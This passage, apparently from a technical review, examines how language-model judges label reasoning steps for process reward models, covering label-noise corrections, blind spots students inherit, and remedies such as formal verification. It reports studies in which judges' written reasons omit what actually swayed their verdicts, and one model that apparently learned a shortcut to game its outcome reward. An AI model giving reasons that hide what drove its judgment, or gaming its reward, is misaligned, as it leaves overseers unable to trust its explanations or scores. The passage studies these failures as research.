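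They also don't show that the wrong ending caused it. A judge might have objected to sentence 5 even without knowing the answer. One could test this by giving a judge the same sound opening steps twice, once with an ending that reaches the gold answer and once with an ending that doesn't. If the judge accepts fewer of the opening steps in the second version, the ending is responsible. For now, we can only infer this effect in an outcome-conditioned judge from the re-check in its prompt.

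### When the recorded answer is wrong

The gold answers in a dataset can be wrong. Suppose someone copying the circle problem drops the minus sign and records the answer as 1. A solver finds the period of 4, works out that four consecutive numbers add up to 15, and correctly concludes that the missing number is −1. Because −1 doesn't match 1, the outcome-conditioned judge checks the steps again for an error that isn't there. It may correctly label every step as right, or it may rely on the gold answer and mark a step as wrong, most likely the last subtraction.

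One wrong reference answer affects every trace for its problem. Zheng and colleagues collected about 14 traces per problem, so if 25 of their 2,500 problems had wrong reference answers, around 350 traces would be at risk. The re-check would also miss any trace that reached the same wrong answer.

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge follows a reference that contradicts its own knowledge. The study used factual questions with short answers and replaced the reference with a different name or term. In a question about a goalkeeper, for example, it replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who never played football. The judge then had to decide whether a candidate answer was correct according to the reference. Half of the candidates matched it, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

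Many judges ignored the reference. On SciQ, a science question dataset, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when Lee and colleagues replaced the reference with a random answer from the same dataset. Llama 3.3 70B fell to 36.2%, which is worse than guessing. The most common error was rejecting a candidate that matched the reference. The drop almost disappeared when the replacement was an answer the judge believed, so the judges could grade against a reference but relied on their own knowledge when the two conflicted.

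Reasoning models' scores fell less on the same test. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The ordinary version of Qwen3-30B fell from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the version that reasons before answering fell from 99.0% to 85.2%. Prompting GPT-4o to reason, however, increased its drop from 48.7 to 66.2 points.

Judges also followed plausible replacements more often than random ones. GPT-4o still scored 77.1% on SciQ with a plausible wrong reference, and GPT-5 scored 98.1%. Most mistakes in mathematics datasets are probably plausible ones, such as a lost sign or the answer to a slightly different question.

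Lee and colleagues count it as a failure when a judge overrules its reference answer, which makes sense if the task is to grade against an answer key. But a judge that labels steps should overrule a wrong reference answer, because following it would produce wrong labels. The models that did best in this test could therefore be the most vulnerable to wrong reference answers in a dataset.

The results on Han and colleagues' mathematics traces are more encouraging for strong judges. With a wrong solution as the reference, Qwen3-32B rejected 36 of the 50 correct traces and Gemma3-27B rejected 44, but the unnamed state-of-the-art model rejected only 15. The prompt described the reference as an expert's work and instructed the judges to compare the trace with it, so the strongest model must often have detected that the reference was wrong.

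Mathematics may make this easier than factual questions do. A judge can check a derivation line by line, but it can't tell from the name Jens Lehmann alone whether that answer is right. The judges in Han and colleagues' test could also look for the mistake in the wrong solution. A judge that has only a wrong final answer can't do that, so it would have to trust its reading of the trace.

This is also the only one of the two studies that looks at where in an answer the judge finds errors. The wrong reference increased the average distance between the first error marked by the judge and the first marked by the experts from 3.0 to 4.7 sentences for Qwen3-32B, from 4.5 to 5.6 for Gemma3-27B and from 1.2 to 2.1 for the unnamed model. These distances cover only the incorrect traces. The judges also found fault somewhere in the correct traces they rejected, but the paper doesn't analyse which sentences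 they blamed.

### Reasons written to fit the verdict

Zheng and colleagues' judge gives a reason for every label, so someone checking the dataset might read a sample of these reasons to see whether the labels are sound. This check works only if the reasons reflect what led the judge to its labels. A judge that has seen that the solution's final answer matches the reference answer could instead decide that a step is fine because of the match, and then write a reason to fit.

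One part of this worry is *fallacy oversight*, the tendency to ignore broken reasoning when the result is right. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested for it in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), using 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two answers that reached the same correct result, one clearer than the other. They then replaced the clearer answer with a version that had broken reasoning but still reached the right result. A judge that looks at the reasoning should now switch to the other answer.

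Lukassen and colleagues mainly studied typed decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. Most are adapted language models. For the median model, the probability of preferring the first answer fell by 0.83 after the change, so it usually detected the broken reasoning. In many other tests, the same models were easily misled. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone lowered a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%.

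This result is encouraging for traces that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, but the task was easier than labelling steps. The judge was given a sound argument alongside the flawed one and only had to choose between them, while an outcome-conditioned judge gets a single trace and has to decide which steps are wrong.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) tested whether a judge's written reasons reveal what influenced its verdict. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose between pairs of answers to everyday questions and between pairs of short stories, with labels saying who had written each text or when. On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when the labels dated it to 2025 and the second answer to 1950, but 42% of the time when the labels were swapped. For Gemini, the rate fell from 58% to 42%.

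The judges never mentioned the labels in their reasons. They wrote about clarity, fluency and completeness, so someone who read only their reasons would not have known that the dates mattered.

Marioriyad and colleagues asked for the choice before the reason, the same order as in Zheng and colleagues' output format. Gemini 3 Pro may work through the steps before it writes its output, which would make the order matter less, but the printed reason would still be an account written after that work.

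*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) studied what happens when a judge receives new information after its verdict, which resembles the re-check in Zheng and colleagues' prompt. Five small open models compared two summaries of a document, usually two paraphrases with the same content. Labels stated whether a language model or an older summarising program had written each summary. The judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped, then learned the true labels. They changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same.

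Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference, and 76% to 82% of verdicts still changed. The share fell to between 5% and 22% when the judges had to commit to their evidence first, by writing notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts and then scoring the summaries using only those notes. Part of this improvement probably comes from ties, because these judges declared most pairs equal and so had less to revise.

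Zheng and colleagues' prompt is closer to the version that didn't help, because it lists criteria but doesn't make the judge commit to its first assessments.

Unlike the authorship of a summary, which is irrelevant to its quality, a mismatch with a correct gold answer is a good reason to revise the labels. But the judge may pick the wrong step and then write a reason that sounds just as convincing as a true one. For example, Qwen3-32B's objection to sentence 5 of the circle problem reads like competent mathematics, and most of its claims about the period are correct.

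None of these three studies used step labels, so we can only infer that their findings apply to a judge that knows the final answer. The closest evidence on steps is Zhou and colleagues' experiment, in which Qwen3-8B's verdict on a step seemed to be partly determined before it wrote its analysis. Until someone tests the judge itself, the reasons it gives for a label are weak evidence that the label is right. A better check would be to change only the gold answer in the prompt and see which labels change.

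## Which labelling errors the student learns and how they are reduced

Some of the judge's labelling errors have almost no effect on the student, but it learns others and repeats them on new problems. Whether the errors follow a pattern the student can detect often matters more than how many there are.

### Errors at a constant rate

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) study a learner that sees only noisy labels, where each true label has been flipped independently with some small probability. This probability can differ between the two classes but is the same for every example within a class.

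For step labels, let p now be the chance that the judge accepts a flawed step, and q the chance that it rejects a sound one. Suppose that a step has probability h of being sound, given everything the student can see. The judge labels it 1 if it is sound and the judge accepts it, or if it is flawed and the judge accepts it anyway:

P(label = 1) = h(1 − q) + (1 − h)p = (1 − p − q)h + p

With enough data, a student trained with cross-entropy outputs this probability as its score. As long as p + q is below 1, the score rises with h, so the student still ranks steps in the right order. But its threshold moves. The score reaches 0.5 when

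h = (0.5 − p) / (1 − p − q)

With p = 0.4 and q = 0.02, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.58 = 0.17, so the student accepts any step that is at least 17% likely to be sound. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.15, the threshold rises to 0.4 / 0.75 = 0.53. If p and q are equal, it stays at 50%.

If p is above 0.5, a student that fits the judge's labels perfectly never scores a step below 0.5, so it accepts every step. On Hard2Verify, the benchmark of recent competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 56% of the wrong steps and Llama 3.3 70B accepted 90%, so labels from either judge would have this effect. GPT-5's error rates there (p = 0.21, q = 0.06) would put the threshold at about 40%.

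This kind of distortion is easy to repair if p and q are known. One can move the cut-off from 0.5 to (1 + p − q) / 2, which is 0.69 for the lenient judge with p = 0.4 and q = 0.02. Natarajan and colleagues correct the loss instead. Let L₁ be the student's loss on a step if the true label is 1, and L₀ its loss if the true label is 0. The corrected losses are

- for a step that the judge labelled 1: [(1 − p)L₁ − qL₀] / (1 − p − q)
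- for a step that the judge labelled 0: [(1 − q)L₀ − pL₁] / (1 − p − q)

Averaged over the judge's errors, these equal L₁ for sound steps and L₀ for flawed ones, so the student learns as if from the true labels. To estimate p and q, people have to label a sample of the steps the judge labelled.

### When the rates depend on the final answer

An outcome-conditioned judge's error rates probably vary between traces. Zheng and colleagues' prompt has the judge re-check its labels only if the final answer is wrong, which should make it stricter on those traces. The two pairs of rates above are invented, but a single judge could have both, with p = 0.4 and q = 0.02 on traces that end in the gold answer and p = 0.1 and q = 0.15 on the others.

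*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) covers this situation by letting both rates vary from one example to the next, as long as their sum stays below 1. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) derives the formula above for each example using that example's own rates, so the threshold also varies between examples.

The ranking can also be wrong if the student has the gold answer in its input, as Zheng and colleagues' student does, and can predict how each trace will end. A step that is 30% likely to be sound, in a trace with the right answer, then scores 0.4 + 0.58 × 0.3 = 0.57. A step that is 50% likely to be sound, in a trace with a wrong answer, scores 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.48. The step less likely to be sound gets the higher score, and no choice of cut-off fixes that. A student that can't predict the ending blends the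 two sets of rates according to the value of the prefix.

One could estimate p and q separately for traces with right and wrong answers, since a program can check which answers are right, and correct the loss for each group. Zheng and colleagues collected human grades for whole traces but report no human step labels, so their data don't provide these estimates.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* tests labelling errors that depend on the final answer. It trains a PRM using only one label per trace, which records whether the final answer was right. To imitate traces that reach the right answer despite containing errors, it replaces between 5% and 20% of the correct training traces with traces that contain errors, and keeps the label "correct". The paper reports that the PRM's F1 on ProcessBench was robust to this. On hard problems, however, the share of right-answer traces that contain errors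 can be much larger, and on Omni-MATH it was about half.

### Random and patterned errors

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) shows that a learner's estimate of the true label probabilities depends on both how many labels are wrong and which examples are mislabelled.

In experiments, models often tolerate artificial noise in their training signal. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most solvers trained with up to 30% of their rewards corrupted did about as well as those trained with clean rewards. Results varied at higher rates. Qwen tolerated 70% corruption in mathematics and science but did worse at 50% on graph problems. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) warns that real errors are often systematic, so robustness to random noise may not extend to them.

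In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (November 2026), Yue and Vance directly tested which errors a model carries over to new questions. In 814 reinforcement learning runs, they trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Some graders were language models, and others were artificial, with errors that Yue and Vance had placed by hand.

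Errors on single answers barely carried over to new questions. On training questions, a judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points, or 9% of the original. The table shows this percentage for several kinds of error.

| What the grader does | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
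| Rewards wrong answers chosen by a hash | 1% |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 4% |
| Rewards wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
| Rejects the right answers that a strict judge rejects | 17–27% |
| Rewards long answers even if they are wrong | 67% |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 77–87% |

A hash turns text into an effectively arbitrary number, so no model could predict which answers that grader would reward. Errors that depended on an answer's length or a question's type, which are easy to recognise, carried over most.

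The most extreme example concerns the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for one, and Llama-3.1-8B could answer 12 of these correctly. A judge at a strict setting rejected 11 of the 12 answers. After training, Llama said "I don't know" when asked for 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously known, none of which were in the training data. It still answered questions about present-day states. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the former-state capitals right, so it hadn't forgotten them.

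To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the refusals, the researchers changed only those verdicts. They used a more lenient setting, at which the grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them. Across all held-out questions, Llama refused 8% with the twelve answers accepted and 6% with them rejected, so the overall refusal rate would not have revealed the problem.

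Enough random errors can also do harm. When Yue and Vance spread a strict judge's rejections at random across the training questions, Llama refused to answer 95% of the questions about capitals of former states and 60% of those about capitals of present-day states. The student had become reluctant to answer questions in general, not just those in one category.

### Why a vote of judges didn't help

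Combining several judges would fix the problem if they rejected different right answers, but in Yue and Vance's experiments they mostly rejected the same ones. When one of four judges from different developers rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges, set to be equally strict, rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers. The students trained on its labels refused 85% and 95% of the former-state capitals they had known. A looser vote rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train a student with it.

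High agreement with people doesn't rule out an error that all the judges share. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), a benchmark for PRMs that score the actions of tool-using agents, used a vote of three models to clean its data, and the results agreed with human judgments in 96 of 100 sampled cases. The twelve former-state questions were only 1.6% of Yue and Vance's training set, so a judge could get all of them wrong and still agree with people 98% of the time.

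Showing the judge the correct answer did help. When the same judge had the reference answer in its prompt and used its normal threshold, the students trained with it refused none of the former-state capitals. However, the reference answer is all a judge needs to grade a factual question. An outcome-conditioned judge can use it to check little more than the last step, so it can still have blind spots about the earlier steps.

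### Is a cheap judge good enough?

Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues seem to reach a more optimistic conclusion in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (September 2026). They trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. A judge scored each response against a list of criteria, and the score served as the reward. Three expensive frontier models provided the reference verdicts used to measure the judges' accuracy and to grade the trained models.

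The inexpensive open model Gemma 4 26B produced, on average, 95% of the improvement from the best judge in each setting, for about 1% of what grading with the frontier models would have cost. A judge's agreement with the frontier models only roughly predicted how well its students did. The small open model gpt-oss-20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 0.37 on the medical tasks, compared with 0.46 for one trained with Grok. Very poor judges harmed their students. LFM2 24B, whose F1 was only 0.54 on the hard medical tasks, left the smallest student well below its starting level.

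These results don't contradict those of Yue and Vance. Plesner and colleagues report average scores, which can look normal even when a model fails an entire category of questions. The frontier models that graded the students might also share the judges' doubts, as Plesner and colleagues acknowledge, in which case the grading would not detect a blind spot. Their tasks also had no fixed reward for "I don't know", and it was such a reward that let Llama score higher by giving up on former states.

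The weak link between agreement and results even fits Yue and Vance's findings, since an F1 score counts errors whether or not they form a pattern. Plesner and colleagues didn't study which errors matter. Checking whether their students had blind spots would require human grades broken down by question type.

### What would carry over to a PRM

Both studies trained models to answer questions, whereas a PRM learns to reproduce step labels and cannot answer "I don't know". Neither study tested step labels, so the exact percentages are unlikely to carry over to PRMs.

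The distinction between random and patterned errors probably applies here too. If the judge mislabels one unusual step, the student can at most memorise that label, because it doesn't apply to other steps. But if the judge regularly accepts symmetry arguments without checking them, those labels reinforce one another, and the student can learn to make the same error on new symmetry arguments. The same is true if the judge regularly marks down harmless restatements or valid but unfamiliar methods.

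Leniency towards right answers is also a pattern, and it may be one of the easiest for a student that has the gold answer to learn.

A cut-off can also make the student reject every step of a kind that the judge rejects only some of the time. Suppose the judge accepts 45% of the sound steps that use some unfamiliar method, and the student can recognise the method but can't tell the accepted steps from the rejected ones. The student scores them all 0.45, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it rejects every one. Yue and Vance saw a similar exaggeration with the strict judges, where Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

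Yue and Vance recommend that anyone training with a judge first count how often it rejects each kind of question. For step labels, the equivalent would be to have people check a sample and then calculate p and q for each kind of step, separately for right and wrong final answers.

### Replacing labels that the student disagrees with

Most of the published remedies address the noise in Monte Carlo labels, where chance plays a larger part than in a judge's labels. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* starts from 128,000 traces with such labels. A language model first discounts the continuations that succeeded only by correcting the step in question. Training then goes as follows:

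1. Train a PRM on the current labels.
2. Use it to score every step in the training data.
3. If a score differs from the label by more than a set amount, replace the label with the score.
4. Train again on the new labels.

The researchers did three rounds of replacement, with the allowed difference falling from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. The average F1 on ProcessBench was 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the language model's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated training. (The accuracies in the same table imply about 47 for the middle figure, so the corrections may deserve a little more of the credit.)

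The method assumes that most labels are right, and therefore that when the student's prediction differs sharply from a label, the prediction is more likely to be right. This is reasonable if the errors are scattered. If the judge makes the same error consistently, the student learns the error, and its predictions no longer differ from the wrong labels.

The method could even make the labels worse. Suppose the judge accepts 95% of the unjustified symmetry arguments. The student then gives such arguments a score of about 0.95. This is close to the wrong labels of 1, so the procedure keeps them all. The correct labels of 0 are far from the score, so the procedure replaces them with 0.95, which would remove the only evidence in the data that these arguments are unjustified.

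### Allowing for the ability of the labelling model

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with the human labels in ProcessBench to find where the Monte Carlo labels are wrong. If the model that writes the continuations is poor at a problem, it fails even from correct steps, so the labels place the first error too early. If the model is good at the problem, it often corrects an error, so the labels place the first error too late, usually by only a few steps.

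Their method first measures c₀, the share of attempts in which the model solves the problem from the beginning. Let cₜ be the share of continuations from step t that reach the gold answer. For the two steps before the apparent first error, the label is

min(cₜ / c₀, 1)

Steps before the apparent error get a label of 1, and the apparent error gets a 0. If the model solves the problem 75% of the time but only 3 of its 8 continuations from step t succeed, the label for step t is 0.375 / 0.75 = 0.5. Dividing by the model's overall success rate allows for its limited ability, and labels between 0 and 1 allow for uncertainty about exactly where the error is.

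Ding and colleagues also save computing time by labelling every step of a trace as correct, without checking it, if the trace reaches the right answer. This is fairly safe because they use only problems that the model usually solves, but any flawed step in a trace that reaches the right answer is still labelled correct.

A 7-billion-parameter student trained on 197,000 of these traces had an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on the human labels of PRM800K. Ding and colleagues also report an improvement of 39.2 points, but that is relative to an untrained model prompted to act as a judge, so it doesn't measure the gain from cleaning the labels. The new student is much stricter than the one trained on human labels. On OlympiadBench, it located the first error in 44.2% of faulty traces, compared with 35.7% for the other student, but it accepted only 47.8%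 of error-free traces, compared with 87.3%.

For an outcome-conditioned judge, the closest equivalent would be to exclude problems that the judge can't solve, as Han and colleagues did when they trained solvers. This would remove some errors caused by a lack of ability, but not those caused by habit. Yue and Vance's strict judge rejected a right answer to each of a set of trivia questions, but could answer between 67% and 81% of those questions itself.

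### Learning how reliable a score is

Another approach leaves the labels unchanged and trains the student to estimate how reliable its own scores are. In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, the training data record how many of 16 continuations from each step reached the right answer. Standard PRM training would convert 12 successes into a label of 0.75, although another 16 continuations might give 10 or 14.

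The new PRM predicts two numbers for each step. One is μ, the expected success rate, which serves as the ordinary score. The other is the concentration κ, which is high if the model is confident in μ. Together they define a probability for every possible number of successes from 0 to 16, and the main part of the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the number that actually occurred. A high κ concentrates the probability near 16μ, so the student pays a large penalty if it is confident and wrong. The uncertainty of a score is

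σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

For a score of 0.8, σ is 0.2 if κ = 3 and 0.05 if κ = 63.

Marking down solutions with many uncertain steps helped the PRM choose the best of 16 solutions to mathematics problems with images. Average accuracy rose by 1.29 to 3.37 points over a standard PRM, depending on the base model. The PRM's ability to find wrong steps hardly changed, with overall F1 on human step labels moving by between −0.6 and +1.2 points.

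An outcome-conditioned judge usually gives only one verdict per step. The probability of a single acceptance is μ, whatever the value of κ, so the student can't learn from this loss how reliable its scores are. Running the judge 16 times on each trace would give a count of acceptances, but a judge that consistently makes the same mistake would accept the flawed step every time, and the student would learn to be confident that the step is correct.

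### Labels from formal verification

Replacing the judge with software that checks logic and proofs removes the judge's systematic errors from the labels. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*. In their method, FoVer, a language model writes solutions in a formal notation, and then either Z3 or Isabelle checks each step separately.

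Z3 checks a step in formal logic by looking for a case where the premises the step uses are true but its conclusion is false. If there is none, the conclusion follows and the step is correct. For example, suppose a step derives C from the premises B and "if A, then B". Both premises are true whenever B is true, even if C is false, so the step is wrong.

This would also handle the symmetry argument about x + y = 10, if someone translated it into this form. If the only premise is that swapping x and y changes nothing, it doesn't follow that the maximum is at x = y. The step therefore fails in both the xy problem and the x² + y² problem, and the final answer doesn't affect its label.

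Kamoi and colleagues created 40,000 labelled steps from logic exercises and easy mathematics problems, half of them wrong, and trained two small models on them. They tested the models on ordinary written solutions in ProcessBench. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct step scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The improvement was about as large on Omni-MATH, although its problems are far harder than the training problems. The baselines were the same models before training, so the results don't show whether formal labels are better than a judge's.

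The gain was smaller for choosing the best of seven solutions, where average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.0% to 54.7% with the Llama PRM and from 64.8% to 66.2% with the Qwen PRM.

Kamoi and colleagues suggest that formal labels can also make a PRM too strict about steps that are imprecise but acceptable. In one solution, the solver rounded 5.444… to 5.44 while looking for a whole number between 4.2 and 5.44. The rounding was harmless, but the trained Llama model lowered its score for the step from 1.00 to 0.68.

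Of these four remedies, only FoVer prevents a judge's consistent errors from reaching the student, and only for steps that a solver can write formally. For steps in ordinary prose, comparing the judge's labels with Monte Carlo labels can catch some of these errors, but not those that both methods make.

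## Other ways to get step labels from final answers

Checking a final answer against the gold answer gives one bit, right or wrong, for a trace that may have ten or more steps. Two traces for the same problem that end in the same answer get the same bit, however different their reasoning is. Suppose two solvers maximize xy given x + y = 10. One uses the bad symmetry argument, the other writes xy = 25 − (x − 5)², and both answer 25. If an outcome-conditioned judge rejects a step in the first trace and none in the second, the difference must come from its reading of the steps, because the gold answer is the same in both prompts.

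Final answers to many problems can reveal flaws that the answer to one problem doesn't. The symmetry argument gives a wrong answer for x² + y², so a model trained on enough traces could learn that such arguments often go with wrong answers. But if a flaw never changes the final answer, no number of final answers will reveal it.

### Eight continuations from each step

Monte Carlo estimation gets more bits per trace by generating more final answers. Let K be the number of continuations from step t, aₖ the final answer of continuation k and a* the gold answer. The share of successes is

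cₜ = (1/K) Σₖ 1[aₖ = a*]

where 1[…] is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. The soft label for step t is cₜ itself, and the hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeded and 0 otherwise.

The symmetry argument from earlier shows how the soft and hard labels can differ. This example uses K = 8 and invented counts. In the xy problem, all eight continuations reach 25, so both labels are 1. In the x² + y² problem, seven continuations answer 50, but one uses x = 10 and y = 0 and reaches the correct answer, 100. The soft label is only 1/8, but the hard label is still 1.

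Chance also affects the hard labels. If a prefix has value v, all eight continuations fail with probability (1 − v)⁸, which is 0.4% for v = 0.5, 10% for v = 0.25 and 43% for v = 0.1. The solver got the tan 100° problem right about once in a thousand attempts, so a sound opening step there would get a hard label of 0 about 99% of the time. A flawed step with a value of 0.1 would get a label of 1 about 57% of the time.

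Zhang and colleagues tested stricter rules that required a larger share of successes for a step to count as correct. They found that results got worse as the threshold rose, so they recommend the hard label described above. This is probably because stricter rules reject too many sound steps on hard problems. If a step had to lead to success in more than half of its eight continuations, a sound step with a value of 0.5 would fail 64% of the time.

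### Judge labels and Monte Carlo labels on the same traces

In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 traces once by Monte Carlo estimation and once with a judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They trained a third PRM on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K. The table shows the F1 scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
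|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo estimation | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The Monte Carlo labels were best on grade-school problems and by far the worst on the two hardest sets. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on them accepted only 41.3% of the error-free traces, compared with 97.1% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Many sound steps on hard problems had probably received a label of 0.

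This judge didn't have the gold answer, so the experiment compares a model that reads only the steps with a program that has the answer but doesn't read the steps. An outcome-conditioned judge has both the steps and the answer, so neither row shows how good its labels would be.

The PRM trained on labels from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct also averaged almost 15 points less on ProcessBench than Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself, which scored 61.2 when prompted as a judge. That model dates from 2024, and today's judges are much better. Even in 2024, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 as a prompted judge.

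When the PRMs were used to choose the best of eight solutions, the order was reversed. Average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 65.9% with Monte Carlo labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels. The differences are small, and majority voting did better than all three, at 66.2%. But the reversal makes sense, because this test counts only whether the chosen final answer is right, which is what Monte Carlo labels predict.

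### Keeping only the traces where both methods agree

Zhang and colleagues then kept only the traces on which the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed about where the first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 traces. A PRM trained on those traces scored about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and far better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

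In a larger experiment, the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million. Before filtering, it made little difference whether the PRM trained on hard or soft labels, but afterwards hard labels were clearly better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise had hidden the difference, and that soft labels train a PRM to give sound steps lower scores whenever some continuations fail.

The judge isn't given the gold answer, so it can't accept a bad step just because the final answer is right. The gold answer affects the data only through the continuations, and a wrong label survives only if both methods make the same mistake. The symmetry argument in the xy problem could still be mislabeled, because its continuations succeed and a careless judge might accept it.

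Zhang and colleagues released a 7-billion-parameter PRM built with this filter. It scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, 12 points more than the much larger judge that had labelled its data. The filter probably explains some of the difference, but the PRM also started from a model specialised in mathematics, which the judge was not.

### A trace as a bag of prefixes

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses *multiple instance learning* instead of continuations or a judge. This technique is for problems where only groups of items have labels. Each group, or bag, counts as positive if at least one item in it is positive. For example, a pathologist might record that a slide contains cancer without marking where, and a program then has to learn which regions are cancerous.

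Here, the bag is a trace and the items are its prefixes. A prefix is positive if it contains an error. The PRM gives each prefix a probability of error, pₜ. During training, a formula combines these probabilities into one prediction for the trace, and the loss compares that prediction with whether the final answer was wrong.

The researchers first combined the step error probabilities by taking their maximum, since one error is enough to make a trace faulty. This failed because the PRM became an outcome reward model. The last prefix is the whole trace, so the PRM could predict the outcome from that prefix alone. On wrong-answer traces, its error probabilities stayed near zero until the last step and then jumped.

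They replaced the maximum with a weighted average that favours the prefixes with the highest error probabilities:

p̂ = Σₜ wₜ pₜ, where wₜ = exp(pₜ/α) / Σⱼ exp(pⱼ/α)

Suppose a trace has three prefixes with error probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. Their ordinary average is 0.6 and their maximum is 0.9. The formula gives 0.71 with α = 1 and 0.85 with α = 0.2. A smaller α moves the result toward the maximum, but every prefix keeps some weight, so the early ones still affect the PRM's training.

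Math-Shepherd is a public dataset of about 445,000 traces with Monte Carlo step labels. A 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on these traces, using only whether each final answer was right, averaged 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for one trained on the Monte Carlo labels. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the scores were 37.6 and 21.8. The extra final answers from the Monte Carlo continuations therefore produced worse step labels than this method got from the original final answers alone.

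The result is still poor on hard problems. On Omni-MATH, the 7-billion-parameter PRM found the first error in only 11.3% of the faulty traces.

The paper also proves that, with enough data and a small enough α, a PRM that classifies every prefix correctly has the lowest possible loss. The proof assumes that a trace is labelled faulty exactly when it contains an error, which is untrue of traces that reach the correct answer through flawed steps. It also assumes that sound prefixes do not occur too much more often in faulty traces than in error-free ones. The opening of the tan 100° solution comes close to violating this second condition, since about 999 of every 1,000 attempts at the problem fail. If every attempt at a problem fails, the final answers provide no evidence that any opening step is sound.

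In the noise test, the researchers labeled traces with errors as "correct". The test began with clean labels that avoided the first difficulty because they came from the human step labels in PRM800K. A trace counted as faulty if a person had marked any step wrong. With these clean labels and a different base model, Qwen3-4B, the PRM scored 64.3. Replacing 20% of the correct traces with faulty ones lowered the score to 62.0. These scores therefore show how added noise affects the method, but they don't show how it would score with labels from final answers.

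### Rewarding only the verdict on the final answer

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents TIPS, a method that trains a model to read a trace, reason about it in writing, label each step and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise, and nothing checks the step labels.

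Training compares several assessments of the same trace. Each assessment's *advantage* is its reward minus the average reward of the group. If six of eight assessments predict the outcome correctly, those six have an advantage of 0.25 and the other two have −0.75. Training then makes every word of the six more likely, including their step labels, and every word of the other two less likely. If checking the steps carefully helps the model predict the outcome, careful checking becomes more common.

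With only 3,200 traces, the average F1 of Qwen3-4B-Thinking on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The instruction-following version of the model rose from 63.8 to 77.7. A PRM that Fan and colleagues trained from the instruction-following version, on Monte Carlo labels cleaned with the SCAN method, scored 61.7.

The 3,200 final answers contain at most 3,200 bits, which is far too little to teach a model how to check mathematics. The ability must already have been in the model, and the training made the model use it more reliably. Three other results support this reading:

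- When the model had to output the labels without reasoning first, the training raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 points with reasoning.
- Training the same model to solve problems instead of assessing traces left its F1 at 62.8, so better problem-solving doesn't explain the gain.
- Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model, quickly got better at predicting outcomes, but its F1 peaked early in training and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it had found a shortcut for guessing whether the answer was right.

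Two annotators with doctoral-level training also checked 60 of the instruction-following model's assessments. The model correctly identified the first error in 47 of them and accurately explained it in 38 of those 47.

Fan and colleagues support the method with a theorem from information theory. Let Z be the model's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome and R what the model represents internally before it starts writing. The theorem gives a minimum for how much the reasoning reveals about the step labels:

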